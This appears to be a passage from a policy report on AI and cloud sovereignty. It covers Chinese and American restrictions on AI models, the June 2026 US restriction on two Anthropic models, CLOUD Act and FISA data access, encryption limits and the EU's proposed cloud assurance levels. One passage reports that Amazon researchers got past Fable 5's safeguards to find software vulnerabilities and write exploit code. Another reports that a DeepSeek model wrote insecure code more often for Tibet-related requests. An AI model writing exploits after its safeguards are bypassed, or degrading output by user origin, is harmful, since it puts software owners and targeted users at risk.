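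The start-up figure is also the least certain of these results. A purchasing rule could increase open-source contributions quite directly by giving suppliers a reason to write such software, but its effect on the creation of new companies would be less direct. France also created a public investment bank, Bpifrance, at the end of 2012 and launched La French Tech, a programme to promote start-ups, the following year. Comparing France with other countries cannot separate the effects of these policies from those of the circular.

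The 2012 rule also favoured a type of software licence, whatever the supplier's nationality. A German or American company could win a French contract by offering open-source software, and a French start-up could build on that software without paying for it. Nagle's results are therefore better evidence for asking suppliers to publish their models than for giving contracts to Mistral.

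## Barriers to foreign AI models and limits on exporting one's own

Purchasing preferences change only what the government buys, but other rules affect the whole market by keeping foreign models from the public or stopping domestic companies from selling abroad. China keeps foreign chatbots out more thoroughly than any other large economy, and in June 2026 the United States briefly cut foreigners off from two of the best American models.

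### China's review of public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Companies that use AI only internally or for research are exempt. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and official approval, a requirement that in practice covers nearly every public chatbot.

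The company first tests its own training data and model. Under a 2024 technical standard, its staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then question the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of the risks listed in the standard, which include undermining the socialist system. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so that companies can't pass by making it refuse everything.

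The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials there try out the model and pass the application to the national office, which decides. A company that builds an app on a model the CAC has already approved needs only a simpler registration. By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services.

China's review procedure does not exclude foreign companies by name. But under the 2024 standard, app makers were to use approved foundation models, and none of the leading American ones was on the list. China's internet filters also block ChatGPT. OpenAI itself blocked Chinese developers from its API in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Abolishing the review would therefore probably not bring ChatGPT or Claude to China.

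The review matters more to foreign companies that do sell there. Apple uses OpenAI's technology on iPhones elsewhere, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would work with Alibaba in China. Alibaba might not have won Apple as a customer in an open market. Chinese developers still compete with hundreds of other approved services, so the barrier protects the domestic industry as a whole more than any one champion.

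### American bans on Chinese AI

Texas barred state employees from using DeepSeek on government devices in January 2025, and New York, Virginia and other states followed within weeks. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, from its systems. By July 2026 a wider ban on federal purchases of Chinese models was under consideration, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot.

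The reasons for these bans depend on how people use the model. DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers sends nothing to China, so the remaining worry is how the model behaves. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that one DeepSeek model wrote insecure code in 19% of its tests, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that this was deliberate, and it may be a side effect of political training.

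On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use downloaded Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. They choose the models for their low cost, easy customisation and good performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price.
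3. Much of China's progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
4. China releases the weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for its models.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour.

The chairmen's examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their evidence on Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into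 Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and the chairmen do not appear to accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

Committee chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later provided about $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want the government to track where the models are running, punish illicit copying of American models and support American open models.

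The comparison with Huawei fits some risks better than others. A carrier relies on its equipment maker for repairs and updates, whereas Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba disappeared. Replacing a model can also be easier than replacing radio masts, especially if a company has designed its software to allow switching. But a company that has spent two years adapting one family of models will probably want the next version, which Alibaba could charge for or not publish.

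A ban would help American open-weight developers, so it is a kind of industrial policy as well as a security measure. It would also raise costs for contractors who now use Chinese models, since the chairmen find that no American alternative matches those models on price and performance. Some lawmakers want to address that gap first. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

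### The American restriction of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
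|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary government testing of models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21pm and disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 |
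| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but exempted permanent residents. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available to everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At that point Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced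 AI models*).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, attackers could get most of what the order withheld from other models.

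Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it objected to a letter that gave no details of the concern, and wanted a process set out in law.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

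Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal basis for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied that rule to all foreigners, including those in allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

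A more basic difficulty is that export controls may not cover remote use of a model. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on its server. The US Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over such use, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power.

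Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access could gradually give away the technology, because a rival lab can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules let companies share a program's machine code with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the original source code from it. It is hard to see why the weaker possibility of distillation should count for more. The customer makes a related argument in the lawsuit, but the department lifted the controls a week after the suit began, so a court may never settle the question.

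Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The letter had not gone through the interagency review usual for licences, and he said it did not have to. He also said AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the voluntary testing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

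### Reactions abroad

In the European Commission's first response, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and reports suggested that the Trump administration would refuse the British request (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

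Other politicians focused on the longer term. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that many European politicians who wanted faster development of domestic models looked to Mistral. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, used the episode to urge "swift adoption" of the Commission's technology package, which includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a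 security risk'*).

Some favoured alternatives to a bigger champion. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, preferred alliances and smaller, cheaper models to an all-out race. She doubted that closing the gap was worth the cost if European models were only a few percentage points behind.

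### How a cut-off strengthens the case for champions

Before June, supporters of sovereign AI had to ask finance ministries to insure against something that had not happened. Since then, ministries have had an example that affected allies. For the hypothetical country that would lose €20 billion in a complete cut-off, an independent champion was a better choice than a stored open-weight model only if the yearly risk of a cut-off was above about 4%. Officials who raised their estimate of that risk after June may now prefer the champion.

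But the order also gave officials some idea of how much damage a cut-off might do. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to another American lab. If a cut-off like this does a tenth of the damage of a complete one, then at a risk of 10% the expected yearly cost is €200 million with no precaution, €150 million with the stored model and €340 million with the champion. The June order is therefore a good argument for some backup. It justifies an expensive champion only if officials think the next cut-off will be much longer or wider, though a government that has used a power once may well use it again in a worse dispute.

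A restriction can help a champion commercially even if officials never make this calculation. A bank choosing between an American model and a European one can now count the American model's legal risk against it. The American company cannot remove that risk by cutting its price or improving its product, because its government decides on the restrictions. Any gain for Mistral is hard to measure, because by 16 June it was reportedly already in talks to raise money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, and its later valuation of more than €21 billion was not much higher.

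The order also explains little of the policy that followed, since the Commission had proposed CADA nine days before the letter and Canada had promised Cohere money in 2024. At most, the order probably made such policies easier to pass and fund.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the 23 technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

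Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on its original servers. The Chinese draft would let foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but a company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas. This rule would most affect foreign governments that worry about sovereignty, because they usually want a model installed on their own machines.

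The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so a ministry that has downloaded Qwen could keep using it. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Applying that procedure strictly would conflict with China's strategy so far of publishing models to win users. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Qwen already has more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and argues that wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. But even lenient licensing would let officials hold back a particular model. Countries that rely on Chinese open weights as a backup would keep their current copy but might not get its successor.

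### American trade pressure and the export programme

The US government treats many foreign digital rules as discrimination against American companies. On 16 December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies unless the EU and its members stopped what it called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify.

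Because Mistral is among the companies targeted, it may lose customers in the United States if a European government favours it at home. SAP and Siemens have far more American business to lose, so retaliation gives large exporters like them a reason to lobby their own governments against sovereignty rules. The United States can also press governments directly. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, believes that American pressure also led the Commission to weaken the buy-European rules in CADA.

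The threat is hard to reconcile with American practice, since the federal government tells its agencies to buy American AI and several states ban a Chinese competitor. US officials can argue that security rules against China differ from fining an ally's companies, but Europeans now also cite security as their reason for avoiding American providers.

The United States also encourages foreign governments to adopt its technology. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department selects packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees or political risk insurance. This support resembles what other governments give their champions, except that it goes to groups of companies and is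 for sales abroad.

In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced a National Champions Initiative, through which leading companies from partner countries could join the American packages. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, at the same summit. A local champion that joins a package gets better technology sooner and gives its government a domestic company to deal with, but it would still depend on American suppliers.

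Four months later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that this kind of control may increase American leverage for a while but could push allies to rely less on American AI. The export programme offers insurance against political risk, which normally means interference by the buyer's government, but after June buyers also have reason to ask for insurance against interference by the seller's government.

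## Who can be ordered to hand over data or switch off a service

The American order of June 2026 stopped foreign customers from using two models. A foreign government can also order a provider to disclose what its customers have stored or typed, and the provider may use that material for its own purposes. A safeguard against one of these risks may not protect against the others. For example, a French hospital that keeps its own encryption keys can stop an American cloud company from reading its patient files, but the company could still close the hospital's account.

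### One order under the CLOUD Act

Suppose a US prosecutor investigating bribery wants the emails of a manager at a French company, which keeps them on Microsoft's cloud in a data centre near Paris. Under the CLOUD Act, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The prosecutor asks a US judge for a warrant, and has to show probable cause to believe that the emails contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction.
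2. The prosecutor serves the warrant on Microsoft. No French court has to approve it, and the French company may never hear of it.
3. Microsoft checks whether it has "possession, custody, or control" of the emails.
4. Microsoft can ask the prosecutor to go to the French company instead, or ask the judge to narrow or cancel the warrant.
5. If the judge upholds the warrant, Microsoft must hand over the emails or face penalties for contempt of court.

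The test in the third step was the main change in the 2018 CLOUD Act. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that this test replaced the data's location as the deciding factor. Microsoft had earlier refused to hand over emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that an American warrant did not reach them. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

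A company can control data that it does not physically hold. A parent company probably controls its subsidiary's data if it can require the subsidiary to send it a file, or if its own engineers can log in and copy it. A software supplier with no access to its customer's servers probably does not control the data on them. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a European subsidiary whose directors have the right to refuse their American parent's request.

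US law requires probable cause to obtain the content of messages but sets a lower standard for metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

A provider can object that an order is too broad, or that obeying it would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for the second objection, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the UK and Australia have. The EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the interests of the countries involved. The judge can consider the penalty the provider would face in Europe, but does not have to defer to European law.

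Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, the prosecutor would ask the French authorities to obtain the emails. The Next Web's *Europe's cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* reports that providers cannot rely on a CLOUD Act request alone to justify sending data to the United States, according to the EU's data protection board. Microsoft might then have to choose between an American penalty and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

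European providers can receive foreign orders too. The law firm CMS reports that a Canadian court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce account data that Canadian police wanted. The subsidiary had argued that the data were outside Canada and that it had no access to them. In November 2025, according to Chatham House, a Canadian government white paper warned that foreign legal claims over data stored in Canada threatened the country's own data sovereignty.

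The EU has also made such orders easier between member states. Since 18 August 2026, investigators in one member state have been able to demand electronic evidence directly from a provider in another, except in Denmark. A German prosecutor can therefore demand data from a French company. This matters more to a customer who trusts only French courts than to one who wants protection under European law.

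### Section 702 and the EU–US Data Privacy Framework

American intelligence agencies have more freedom than prosecutors. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of a French National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise the surveillance for up to a year at a time. A special court checks the programme as a whole each year, but does not examine each target.

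Because of this surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice has twice overturned the legal basis for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. In the second case, known as Schrems II after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court ruled in July 2020 that US agencies could collect more data than was proportionate and that Europeans had no effective way to complain to an independent judge. It therefore struck down Privacy Shield, which many companies were using for their transfers. Ireland's regulator later fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States unlawfully.

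The present arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It rests on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and lets Europeans complain, first to an official in the intelligence services and then to a new Data Protection Review Court. Congress did not pass these safeguards into law, so a president could withdraw them without its approval. By April 2026 the Trump administration had shown no sign of doing so, according to the head of France's data protection authority.

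Philippe Latombe, a French deputy, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The court refused in September 2025, partly because it thought a judge's review after bulk data collection could be enough, without prior approval. Latombe appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed President Trump to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chatelain argues that the ruling also ends the independence of the review court, and so removes the framework's foundation. Her conclusion goes further than the ruling, which concerned a different body. Latombe also chaired the inquiry she reported for, so the inquiry was not neutral about his lawsuit. But the FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and its loss of independence gives EU judges a new reason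 to re-examine the arrangement.

The framework settles whether a European company may send personal data to the United States. It cannot block an American order, and it does not cover a manufacturer's designs or a ministry's negotiating papers unless they contain personal data. If the EU's court strikes down the framework, companies will have to justify their transfers in other ways, such as standard contracts backed by an assessment of US surveillance law. Some would probably switch to European providers to avoid that work, which would help domestic firms even if no government had favoured them.

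### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that senators asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never reach the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying "If we are compelled, we provide the data", though they also said the company resisted unfounded requests.

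Carniaux was describing what the law had required since 2018, though many people in Europe treated his testimony as an admission. He did not say that Microsoft had handed over any French public data, and Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told Latombe's inquiry under oath in May 2026 that it never had. Her statement about the past is compatible with his, which was about what Microsoft could promise. Carniaux left the company a few days after testifying, and de Bilbao said the two events were unrelated.

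At the May hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), deputies asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google whether a company would have to hand over French data once a judge had rejected its objections. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contested such orders and might be technically unable to obey them. Amazon's representative said that the situation had never arisen. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said that Google cooperated when a judge asked it to, whether German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French.

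### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against staff of the International Criminal Court, which had investigated American soldiers in Afghanistan and Israel's conduct in Gaza. American companies and their foreign subsidiaries may not supply goods or services to anyone under these sanctions. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned, and in May 2025 newspapers reported that he had lost access to his Outlook mailbox.

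Microsoft denies that it cut off the court. It said in 2025 that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and de Bilbao repeated in 2026 that Microsoft had not stopped its services to the court. The court could have kept its service while one official lost his account, so the denial is consistent with his disconnection. Microsoft's statements do not establish whether the company or the court decided to disconnect him.

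The effect on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, is clearer. The United States put him on its sanctions list in August 2025. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed to the deputies that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use. Guillou also lost hotel bookings and his bank card. In October 2025 the court said it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source product from a German public body. Guillou told the inquiry that the European products were not yet perfect equivalents, but would let the court work independently.

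A US prosecutor needs a judge's approval to obtain someone's emails, but the US government can add a person to a sanctions list without it. Providers' ability to challenge disclosure orders therefore addresses only part of the concern. Anthropic disagreed with the June 2026 restriction but complied the day it arrived.

De Bilbao called the chance of a general shutdown extremely low or even nil, because it would be suicidal for Microsoft, which is expanding its European data centres by 40%. That is a good reason to doubt that Microsoft would choose to shut down its European services, but a weaker one to doubt that the US government would order a company to cut off one court or official, or to withdraw one powerful model, which would harm the company far less.

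### How often US authorities obtain European data

The American companies' main defence is that disclosure is rare. Their transparency reports for the second half of 2025, which Chatelain summarises, give these figures:

| Company | Requests from the US government | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 444 | No disclosure to the US government of business or government content stored outside the country |
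| Microsoft | 5,587 | Content in 16% of cases and metadata in 59%; three warrants produced business content stored abroad, one of them from a European company |
| Google | About 60,000 | Some disclosure in 89% of cases |

Of the 5,587 requests Microsoft received, 115 (2%) were for content stored outside the United States. Google's much larger total includes requests about people with free personal accounts, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a company or ministry. For an ordinary European business, the chance that an American prosecutor will obtain its files in a given year appears to be very small.

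The figures have gaps, however. De Bilbao mentioned one case involving a private company in three years, but Microsoft's reports list one European company in each half of 2025, possibly the same one both times. The companies' assurances mostly concern the content of business files and do not cover metadata or private individuals in the same way, and outsiders cannot check them.

Intelligence requests are harder to count, because US law lets companies publish only broad ranges. For the first half of 2025, Google reported between 0 and 499 FISA requests for content, covering at least 177,500 accounts worldwide, so the average request covered more than 350 accounts. Microsoft reported the same range of requests and at least 33,500 accounts. Neither company is allowed to reveal how many of these accounts belonged to Europeans.

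Latombe asked the companies why Congress was debating FISA again if they disclosed so little under it. But Congress could value the law for its access to private accounts, even if agencies seldom used it against European companies. A stronger objection is that a low average risk offers little reassurance to a ministry or defence contractor that American intelligence has a particular reason to watch.

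### Why encryption protects files better than prompts

Cloud companies encrypt files both in storage and as they travel across a network. By default the cloud company often manages the keys, so it can decrypt the files if a court orders it to. If the customer instead holds its own key, or leaves it with a European company such as Thales, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable data. A customer that loses its key can no longer read its data. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon could tell the deputies what share of their customers use this protection.

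This works for storage because a computer can store a file without reading it. A language model has to process the words. If a hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's record, the following happens:

1. The hospital decrypts the record and sends it over an encrypted connection.
2. The provider's server decrypts it again and turns the text into numbers that the model can use.
3. The model calculates the summary from those numbers, in the memory of the server's processors.
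4. The server encrypts the summary and sends it back.

The provider could copy the record in the second or third step. It might also keep the prompt for some time to check for abuse, and an American order could then require it to hand over the stored copy. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the inquiry that, in general, processing encrypted data in the cloud requires the key to be there too, where the provider can access it.

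Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area of memory, so someone at the cloud company who inspects the server's ordinary memory would see only encrypted data. The customer's system releases the decryption key only after checking that the protected area is running the expected software.

The customer still has to trust the company that made the processor, usually an American one, and the software inside the protected area. If that software saves a readable copy of each prompt, the protection fails. Strubel considers the technology neither reliable nor widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. Chatelain adds that a US court might order a company to find a way around its own safeguards. The protection still makes secret copying much harder, but it cannot keep a service running after an order to stop.

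Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, would be a more complete solution. It is still far too slow for ordinary use with large language models, and Amazon told the inquiry that it had no widely available version.

### Four ways to run a sovereign service

The first three arrangements in the table assume that the servers are in Europe, but their location alone does not protect the customer from any of the three risks.

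| Arrangement | Foreign order to disclose data | Foreign order to stop the service | Provider's own use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US cloud | Exposed; customer-held keys protect stored files but not ordinary prompts | Exposed, possibly at once | Contract and EU law limit it |
| US company's European "sovereign cloud" | Fewer people have access, but the US parent may still have legal control | Can run without the United States; nobody has tested it against an order to the parent | Contract and EU law limit it |
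| US technology run by a European company | Low if the US supplier has no access; the operator must still obey European courts | Keeps running at first, but may lose updates | Depends on the European operator |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | No provider to order, though the customer can receive an order itself | Keeps running; new versions and replacement chips may stop | None |

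Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It is physically separate from Amazon's other clouds, and staff in Europe run it with their own copy of the source code. Amazon promises twelve months' notice before ending any service there. These measures would help if the connection to the United States failed, but they would be less certain to help if the US government ordered Amazon to close the service, because Amazon still owns it and employs the staff who would have to refuse.

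French law on public data favours the third arrangement, in which a European company runs American software. To obtain ANSSI's SecNumCloud certificate, a provider must have its head office in the EU. A single non-European shareholder can own at most 24% of the company, and all non-European shareholders together at most 39%. S3NS, which Thales controls, received the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's technology. Google owns about 5% of S3NS and has a non-voting observer on its board. Google leaves each update on a separate server, and Thales decides whether to install it. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up to run Microsoft's software, was still waiting for its certificate in May 2026.

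An American order could still stop the updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if updates stop. Microsoft's Philippe Limantour told the inquiry that an unmaintained system would take several six-month periods to become seriously unsafe. Chatelain cited ANSSI's estimate that attackers need five days on average to find and exploit a flaw, and other experts' estimate of 24 hours. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Limantour's, since a system can have other defences around a flaw, but they make a year of safe operation without updates look optimistic.

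This protection also costs more. Richard (2025), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a French Senate report, puts the price of certified cloud services at 25–40% above that of the same provider's uncertified ones. The report adds that the cost of certification could keep young European companies out of the market, so a rule against foreign providers could also protect larger domestic ones from new competitors.

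CMS argues that governments should judge providers more by their safeguards, such as encryption and the customer's ability to leave, than by their nationality. The OVHcloud case supports this view for disclosure orders. Ownership matters more for orders to switch off a service, because encryption does not provide a replacement supplier. The EU's proposed CADA would take ownership into account in its higher grades of cloud sovereignty.

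Whether a provider uses its customers' data for its own purposes has the least to do with nationality. Microsoft promises in its contracts not to use business and public-sector customers' data for advertising or commercial insights. A French company that makes no such promise could be a worse choice on this point. Customers should also find out whether the provider trains models on their prompts, how long it keeps them and which of its staff can read them.

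Running an open-weight model on local machines reduces all three risks the most. Microsoft and Google also sell disconnected versions of their clouds that a customer can run in its own building, but the customer then depends on proprietary software that only the American company fully understands. Either way, the customer has to maintain and secure the system, which a large cloud company may do better.

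Keeping data on domestic machines also carries risks. Amazon told the inquiry that, within hours of Russia's invasion in February 2022, it had helped Ukraine secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government bodies. Their local data centres were at risk of destruction, so keeping the records only on Ukrainian machines was riskier than using a foreign provider.

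## The European Union's proposed four levels of cloud sovereignty

France certifies a cloud service as protected from foreign law only if Europeans own most of the company that runs it. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a single scale of cloud sovereignty for all 27 member states in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which is not yet law. Title IV of the act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and set the level each public body must buy.

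The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies the four levels on the grounds that three non-European companies control over 70% of the cloud market. Foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act could force these companies to hand over data or interrupt a service.

### What a provider has to prove

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the tests. The last row of the table gives the Commission's rough estimate of how the separate tasks for which public bodies use cloud services ("use cases") would divide among the levels.

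| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Servers and customer data | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Staff | Support may come from outside the EU | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Provider under foreign control | Yes | Yes, with proof that foreigners cannot reach data or stop the service | Only from countries the Commission recognises | Never |
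| Foreign software | No special test | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Only if no foreign company controls its development |
| Cybersecurity | Current standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Estimated use cases | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

American companies should reach level 1 fairly easily, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have European subsidiaries and data centres. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone has exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers.

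Level 2 is harder for an American company to reach, because it must prove that its legal, technical and organisational measures prevent its parent company and the US government from reaching customer data, disrupting the service or making it enforce foreign sanctions. Microsoft France's legal director told French senators in 2025 that he could not guarantee such protection for customer data. The Commission also says in the proposal that the "sovereign" versions of cloud services sold so far do not solve the problem of foreign laws. An auditor who takes the test literally might therefore reject all of them, while one who accepts customer-held encryption keys and a separate European operating company might pass most.

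At level 3, a foreign-controlled provider qualifies only if the Commission has recognised its country, which must meet six conditions:

- The EU has formally accepted the country's protection of personal data.
- The country cannot use its control of a provider to reach other data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- It cannot force a provider to degrade or stop a service, or to apply sanctions that European law does not accept.
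- It does not hold back advanced technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
- European cloud companies can compete for its public contracts on equal terms.

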